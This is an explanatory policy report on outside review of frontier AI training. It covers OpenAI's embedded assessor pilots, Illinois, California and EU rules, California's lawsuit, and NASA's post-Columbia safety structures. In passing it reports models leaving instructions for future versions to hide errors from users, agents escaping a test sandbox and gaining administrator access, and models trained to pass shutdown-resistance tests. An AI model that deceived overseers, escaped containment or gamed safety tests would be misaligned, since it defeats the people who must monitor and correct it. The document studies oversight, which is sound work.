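- Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

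While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research will see relevant code and data, as well as the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also send questions to intermediate checkpoints. This is much of what Apollo had wanted for its training-run assessments, although OpenAI limits the access to agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

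Transluce has a smaller assignment. For six weeks from early December, it will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff will use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees. They will read the models' unedited reasoning, many records from past training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, including Transluce's refusal of payment, in more detail than the other assessors' published summaries.

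Goodfire will use interpretability (the analysis of a model's internal computations) to monitor and debug training runs. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he also cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

The table compares OpenAI's four arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

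| Term | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misalignment in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring, provisionally | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Internal workings of models in training | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
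| Company approval of assessors | Not reported | Not reported | Required for each person | Not reported | Not reported |
| Models and records | Checkpoints and records from one run | Selected models, checkpoints, code and data | A handful of models, selected evaluations, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exceptions |
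| Employees | Not reported | People OpenAI has approved | People OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Staff may share information as with a colleague |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Not reported | None, under METR's policy |
| Redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Narrow categories defined in advance |
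| Who receives the full report | Not reported | Not reported | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Not reported |

### How a finding becomes public

To see the effect of OpenAI's terms, suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing a training run.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to raise a concern discreetly might well give up at that point.

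If the engineer is on the list, the conversation can go ahead, but Apollo can publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is sensible because employees can misremember or know only part of a story, but it also lets OpenAI, the company being assessed, decline to confirm a true statement.

Apollo might then look for the gap in the monitoring records. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo finds the gap, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, so the published report might omit the evidence for Apollo's conclusion.

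Apollo's protection against these obstacles is that it can tell readers about them. It can report any redactions, or any refusal by OpenAI to attest to something, and explain how they limit the conclusions. Because readers would see the obstruction, OpenAI has a reason to avoid it. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring can't tell whether the matter was trivial or serious.

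Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its agreement bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, the public would not learn of it from the report.

Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, and can go to the committee directly if that fails. Reporting to the committee may do more than publication to change a decision inside the company, because the board can overrule the chief executive. But this depends on the committee being willing to act on a report that outsiders can't read.

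### Comparing the terms with the promise

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo holds that a truly independent evaluation requires an employee's access, including all useful data, logs and documentation, even when the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable. But at OpenAI, Apollo will receive only what it needs to assess subversion.

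According to the same article, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, said outsiders need training data and evaluation logs to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test, such as one that measures whether the model resists being shut down. Without this information, reviewers may not be able to distinguish a safe model from one trained to pass the test, since both can get the same score.

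The agreement with OpenAI does meet one of Apollo's principles, that an assessor must be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has gone further and promised to report which requests for access it made, which ones OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. This should make assessments at different companies easier to compare, since assessors would have to describe the same features of each agreement. Using the standard for disclosure does not by itself show that the pilot meets every condition in it, but it should make any shortfall easier to spot.

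METR had published its own recommendations on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

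The assessors' own descriptions show that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. thezvi agrees, although he is glad the work is happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He also notices that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating to a weaker promise.

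### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to the narrow scope of the assessments and the limits on talking to employees, who can point out what an outsider has overlooked. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to speak to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

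The missing messages may be the most serious gap. One team knew early about the agents' behaviour, but this did not help the staff who handled the July outage. Messages between the teams could show why, while a safety case written after the Hugging Face break-in might not. But company chat also contains personal remarks, customer matters and commercial plans, so an assessor might reasonably start with the channels used by the teams under review.

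Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and set different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms are defensible where the tasks differ, and Transluce describes the screening of its staff as a check on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The objection is stronger when a company can use the same screening to avoid a demanding critic, and OpenAI has not committed to publishing the names of assessors it rejects.

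OpenAI defends the access it has offered. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and have a procedure for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

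Developers have good reason to worry about the security of outside assessors, because an assessor that holds the secrets of several laboratories is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The lack of settled standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and gave METR much wider access. It does explain why OpenAI might begin with a pilot and revise the terms later. Anthropic also showed that a company can protect specific secrets without approving every conversation if it lists the secrets in advance and separates the assessors from their colleagues.

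OpenAI had already raised doubts about its commitment in October, when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The three later said they feared the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had the same access as employees and were not just hired to do a specific job. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

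The Mint article on the dismissals attributes them to the employees' chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. This is compatible with the other account, because employees can break a company's communication rules and also be right about its policy. The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside review. Even so, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious when talking to assessors, particularly when OpenAI has to approve the conversation.

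### After the November announcements

The assessors will need time to produce results. Transluce's six weeks run from early December into January 2027, and Apollo announced its four-month project without a starting date. On 28 November thezvi was still describing the terms announced earlier that month. He also reported an encouraging development: OpenAI had published data on its models' perplexity over time. Outsiders can use such data without an assessor's access, but they can learn little from it about whether the models are safe.

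METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November. METR had been reviewing such reports since 2025, long before its six employees began working inside the company, so the fact that it published these reviews doesn't show what the new access added.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce's list of granted and refused requests should come out before then, and will give outsiders their first direct evidence of how OpenAI uses its discretion.

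## Which laws and agreements require outside review?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Other American laws require developers to publish their safety policies but not to use outside reviewers. European rules go further for the companies that accept them.

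### Compliance and safety

These rules can call for two kinds of outside review. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether the company did what the law or its own policy required. In a safety assessment, the reviewer judges whether the project's risks are acceptable. Suppose a company's policy requires staff to attack the sandbox with each new checkpoint before training continues. A compliance auditor would look for records showing that staff did this on time. A safety assessor would examine whether the attackers were skilled enough and tried the routes that a capable model would find.

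A company can follow a lax policy perfectly and still run a dangerous project, or break a rule in a demanding policy without endangering anyone. Compliance is easier to audit than safety because the auditor can compare the evidence with a written standard, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a training run is safe. Legislators therefore have a practical reason to start with compliance, but a company that writes its own policy also decides how demanding the audit will be.

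### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Reinforcement learning counts towards the computing total. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

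The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would disqualify an auditor. The auditor must also have experience working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.

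Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make them read it on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it harder to support a finding that the company disputes.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, so the developer and the audit firm may be the only ones who read the full report.

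This is mainly a compliance audit, but the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could therefore criticise an arrangement like OpenAI's, in which leaders may decide without waiting for the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether any particular model is safe.

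The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the decision to start or continue a training run is not among the framework's ten required topics.

A company can voluntarily bring training under the audit by putting its training rules in the framework. For example, if OpenAI moved the vetoes it gives three executives from the September guidelines into the framework it publishes under the Act, an auditor would have to check whether the company respected them. But Illinois can fine a company for breaking its framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the framework vague. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for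 each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

The Act's protection for employees covers more of the training process than its audit does. The company may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious incidents if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general. Because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, this protection can cover a warning about a training run that no auditor has examined.

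### California and New York

The Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main difference is that neither earlier law requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose with each new model to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It could satisfy the second requirement by disclosing that none were. If it promises outside evaluation in its framework, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. Like Illinois, California requires confidential summaries of the risks of using models internally.

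New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with SB 53 among laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. Readers can compare a company's policy with its account of what it did, but they have no independent confirmation of either.

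California has since tried to improve the supply of reviewers without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for applying for, qualifying for and losing the designation. Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but not on terms that depend on the findings.

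The designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding that affect their independence, but they don't have to publish what they find at any company. The law gives developers a modest incentive to use these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the scheme, describes it as voluntary.

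SB 813 covers both compliance audits and risk assessments. It defines an AI audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but it designates organisations for their ability to assess risk and doesn't require them to perform compliance audits. The agency's criteria concern models "in operation", so a designation wouldn't necessarily show that an organisation can judge a model halfway through training.

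AB 1405, a bill by California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated AI auditors but would not have required developers to commission a review. Its 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and allowed the public to report misconduct by them.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm), but it doesn't specify that the evaluators must come from outside the company. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

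Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It can also proceed without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

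The second exception is realistic because few people can do the work, but it may weaken the requirement most for unfamiliar dangers, where outside expertise is scarcest and most useful.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy meant to help companies apply the Code. Under it, a company would assess at least four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. After release, outside evaluators would get access to the most capable versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and to its reasoning, so they could test whether the model is dangerous when its safeguards fail.

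European rules also apply earlier in a project than the American ones. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and the company must assess systemic risks continuously from then on. METR suggests running quick tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. Effective compute usually counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

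The company can run the quick tests itself, but the full assessment requires outside evaluators and must take place at least before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore complete a reinforcement learning run before any outsider tested the result. The requirement may not apply at all to an experimental model that never goes on the market.

Outside evaluators assess safety by measuring what the model can do and how well its protections hold. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The public receives summaries only where necessary.

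### Voluntary agreements and proposals

American companies have also accepted outside review by agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI, a signatory, describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor could meet that description by confirming that the controls exist or by judging whether they are strong enough.

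Government institutes test models under separate arrangements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but no veto over a release or a training run. It planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, which also tests models with companies' cooperation. Government experts may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a private assessor doesn't.

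| Instrument | Outside review required | Start | What becomes public | Stages covered | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Release and internal use; training if the company's framework covers it | Compliance |
| California SB 53 | None | 2026 | Framework and reports on new models | Release and internal use | Disclosure only |
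| New York RAISE Act | None | 2027 | Framework and reports on new models | Mainly release and internal use | Disclosure only |
| California SB 813 | None; the state designates reviewers | Criteria due by 2028 | No findings required | Models in operation | Either |
| EU AI Act | None specified | August 2025 | Little required about systemic risks | Risk assessment from pretraining | Safety, judged by the company |
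| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation of systemic risks, with exceptions | On signing | Summaries where necessary | Outside evaluation before and after release | Safety |
| White House Accord | External auditor, voluntarily | September 2026 | No settled terms | No settled terms | Either |
| US institute's agreements | Government testing, voluntarily | August 2024 | No fixed duty announced | Before and after release | Safety |

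Congress might replace some of these arrangements with a binding rule. In November 2026, some federal legislators were proposing a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Illinois can let companies follow federal rules on reporting serious incidents instead of its own Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. An audit that covers only security might not meet that standard.

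OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The companies would share safety standards, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's reason, quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, is to avoid putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage".

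OpenAI's proposed safety thresholds could apply during training. InfoCom reports that the criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. But OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced, what part governments would play, and who would judge a developer's demonstration. Without an outside judge, each company could decide for itself that it had passed. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

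In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* supported independent audits before new systems were released, and suggested that independent review before training might at some point be important. None of the American laws or voluntary agreements above requires independent review before training.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is asking a court to examine OpenAI's safety decisions under older, more general laws. In his suit of 16 November 2026, he alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape.

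The suit also alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. No court has tested these claims.

The case raises versions of both the compliance and safety questions. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A court would assess that claim much as a compliance auditor would, by comparing the company's conduct with its statements. The other main claim, public nuisance, depends more on whether OpenAI's choices endangered the public, regardless of what it had promised.

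OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He says in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the misbehaviour, and points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

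The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation with the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Regular audits could help in such a dispute, because investigators would know that an assessment had been made before the harm occurred and could demand it. Illinois will require companies to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

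Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, and to pay for its alleged violations. Such an order could govern training directly, but the judge would first have to decide what safe training requires.

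## Where should a review unit sit, and who should control it?

Under the Illinois law, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor, although the fee can't depend on the result. Whether such an auditor is independent depends on what the word covers. A reviewer can be free in one respect and constrained in another. Apollo Research, for example, will write its own reports on OpenAI but can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It is therefore more useful to ask about six separate things:

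- Reporting line: who receives the findings, and does that person also answer for the project's deadlines?
- Appointment and dismissal: who picks the reviewers, and who can remove them?
- Budget: who pays, and could the project team cut the money?
- Choice of what to examine: can the reviewers pursue a problem that nobody asked them about?
- Access to raw evidence: do they see logs, checkpoints and staff, or a summary by the project team?
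- Right to publish: who can keep a finding from the public?

An outsider could answer most of these questions from an organisation chart, a budget and a contract. Managers find it harder to pressure a unit that sits far from their project, but its staff usually know less about the system and hear about problems later. NASA has tried more than one compromise since losing the space shuttle Columbia.

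### What the Columbia investigators found

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but programme managers saw no need for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

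NASA's programmes bought safety services from its field centres, and a programme's funding determined how much it could buy. The investigators objected that the programmes were paying the experts who were supposed to oversee them. The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, which compromised the checks before each flight.

The reporting lines also overlapped. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. The job included advising the programme manager on safety and running a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so whoever held it had to assess their own work.

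The safety staff also could not produce much evidence of their own, so they had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against it in meetings where the programme's staff almost always had more information.

NASA had heard similar criticism before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority and its own workforce. NASA created the office but withheld the direct authority. Safety staff across the agency still depended on programmes and centres for funds, so they were less independent than the organisation chart might have suggested. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA still hadn't changed it by 2003.

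The investigators wrote that managers might have understood the threat better if NASA had followed the practices of organisations that handle high risks well. They did not claim that independent reviewers would have saved the crew.

### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed an independent technical authority to end the shuttle programme's control over its own technical standards. The authority would maintain those standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them. It would also analyse hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

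It matters who has the power to define an anomaly. Over 22 years, shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue, so they saw each new one as routine. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in an article by Warwick for FlightGlobal that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA first gave this authority to individuals. The chief engineer, Rex Geveden, delegated his powers to 44 experts through written warrants, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Each warrant covered a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or an engineering discipline. Warrant holders could not report to a programme manager, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. On human safety, they had the same authority as programme managers, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. Any employee could now reach Geveden with at most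 two complaints, whereas technical concerns previously had to go through the management of a field centre and then a mission directorate.

Reviewers also need the means to test a programme's claims. NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center for this purpose, drawing on specialists from across the country. NASA (2004) described the center's work as independent testing, analysis and review of problems throughout the agency. The center gave NASA a source of technical evidence outside the programmes, which the safety staff had lacked before the Columbia accident.

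The warrants did not last. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with a chief engineer for each project. Engineers and programme managers would still answer to the administrator through separate chains of command. Griffin argued that without this separation one set of priorities would dominate, harming either the project or the institution (NASA, 2013).

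Griffin's design called for three certifications before a flight. The technical authority certifies that the requirements are adequate for safe operation, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety organisation certifies that the manager has complied. But engineers who think a manager is making a poor trade-off within the requirements can only argue their case. The programme side has the final say unless the administrator's office overrules it, which Griffin said would be "a big deal".

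The change brought the authority closer to the work. A chief engineer probably knows the project in more detail than a warrant holder who relied on contacts around the agency. Managers can also see more easily who is responsible for what. But the chief engineer is more exposed to the project's pressures. NASA's most senior specialists, called Technical Fellows, keep more distance from projects but do not exercise technical authority.

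NASA later applied the arrangement to all its space flight programmes, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. These officials approve changes to the requirements they own and any waivers from them, and they sit on the projects' control boards. The model's golden rule, according to NASA (2013), is that projects "don't check their own work". Safety staff who can't settle a dispute with a project can take it to the centre director and then to NASA's chief safety officer, neither of whom works for the project manager.

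In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether the arrangement still met the Columbia investigators' intent. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) lists the sources and amounts of funding among its subjects, so the agency evidently thought that the reviewers' funding still needed monitoring. According to the same document, a management council met in September 2018 to approve a plan for carrying out the review's recommendations.

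The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. But NASA had also changed the foam and introduced inspections in orbit, so this record cannot show how much the technical authority contributed.

### Five places for a review unit

An AI company has more options than NASA's two versions. The table describes five of them in their usual form, though a company or legislature could strengthen any of them.

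| Placement | Reports to | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Who chooses what to examine | Raw evidence | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team within research | Head of research | Research leaders | Research budget | Research leaders and the team | Widest access | Company |
| Internal audit | Company's board | Board | Company, through a budget the board approves | Auditors, in a plan the board approves | Wide access, but less skill in reading it | Company |
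| Board committee with its own staff | Full board | Board | Company, through a budget the board approves | Committee | On request | Board |
| Contracted outside body | Company, and sometimes the public | Company | Company or donors | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract |
| Public body | Government or legislature | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | The body, within its legal powers | By legal power or the company's consent | Set by law |

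A safety team within research knows the most about a training run. Its members can read the code, question the engineers and notice a strange log entry on the day it appears, while it is still easy to change course. But the head of research, who wants the model finished, may also control their promotions and computing time. OpenAI's safety teams appear to be in this position. NASA's redesign suggests that a company could reduce the problem while keeping the team in research, by changing who pays its members and giving them someone else to appeal to.

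### Internal audit

Internal auditors check a company's governance, risk management and controls, and report directly to its board. Listed companies and banks have long had them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such auditors could do at an AI developer.

Review units could work at three levels. Model-level audits would test whether dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards are reliable. These are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date fastest. System-level audits would examine the controls around the model, such as access, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits would check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. These are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures.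 In 2017, for example, attackers exploited known flaws that the credit agency Equifax had left unpatched, even though it had documented risk registers and incident procedures.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. In-house auditors can work within the company's security and follow a problem over several years. But if they come from the safety teams, they may audit controls they recently designed, so the company would need a cooling-off period. Outsiders add skill and credibility, but if the company restricts what they see, they may have to rely on its answers. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions, rather than on inspection of the evidence.

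Timing is harder to solve because companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models have been appearing about every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest keeping annual audits for governance and adding automated checks of fast-changing controls. Auditors could also carry out unscheduled reviews after an incident, each taking six to eight weeks.

The auditors would need four kinds of information: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (such as system documentation), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and model weights). Without operational information, an auditor can confirm that a control is documented but not that staff use it. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, so the paper suggests time limits, monitored sessions and isolated rooms. If the company still refuses access,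 the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

The strongest argument for internal audit is that it combines wide access with a reporting line that bypasses the project's managers. However, auditors may know more about procedures than about reinforcement learning, and the public can't see their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. That seems right for outsiders deciding whether to trust the company, but internal audit may still help a board learn whether its own rules work. Gomez and colleagues adapt practices from other industries without testing them at an AI company, so this benefit is a reasonable expectation rather than a demonstrated result.

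### A board committee with its own staff

A board committee can take findings directly to the people who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But its members usually have other jobs, and most could not interpret the logs of a training run. If managers write all the committee's briefings, its members will be reviewing the managers' account of the project. The committee therefore needs to hire its own technical staff, who need access to the same logs as the project team.

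NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was formally independent in this way. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but its support staff have generally been NASA employees. In 1996 the panel concluded that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board does not blame the panel's staffing for the 1996 conclusion, which may have been correct at the time. But the episode suggests that occasional reviews by senior people can miss a slow decline.

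A committee with several specialists of its own would notice more, but they would be too few to follow every training run, and the committee would compete for talent with the research teams it was watching.

### A contracted outside body

An outside body can compare several companies, and its staff don't depend on one developer for their careers. If it is large and permanent, it can also know a project in detail. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit funded by the US government, had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003. It followed an Air Force rocket from the design requirements to the post-flight analysis, and sent the Air Force a formal letter when it had verified that the rocket was ready to launch.

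The Columbia investigators credited the Air Force's independent review process with greatly reducing engineering errors. They reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the Air Force's expendable rockets, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups may have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads, so the gap does not measure the effect of review alone. METR's six people inside Anthropic bring a very different amount of expertise from the Air Force's reviewers.

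*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors examine a whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance. It mainly warns against what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. An auditor may inspect the safest model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or test a configuration that engineers change the following week. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the first problem, since most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

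The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
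| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

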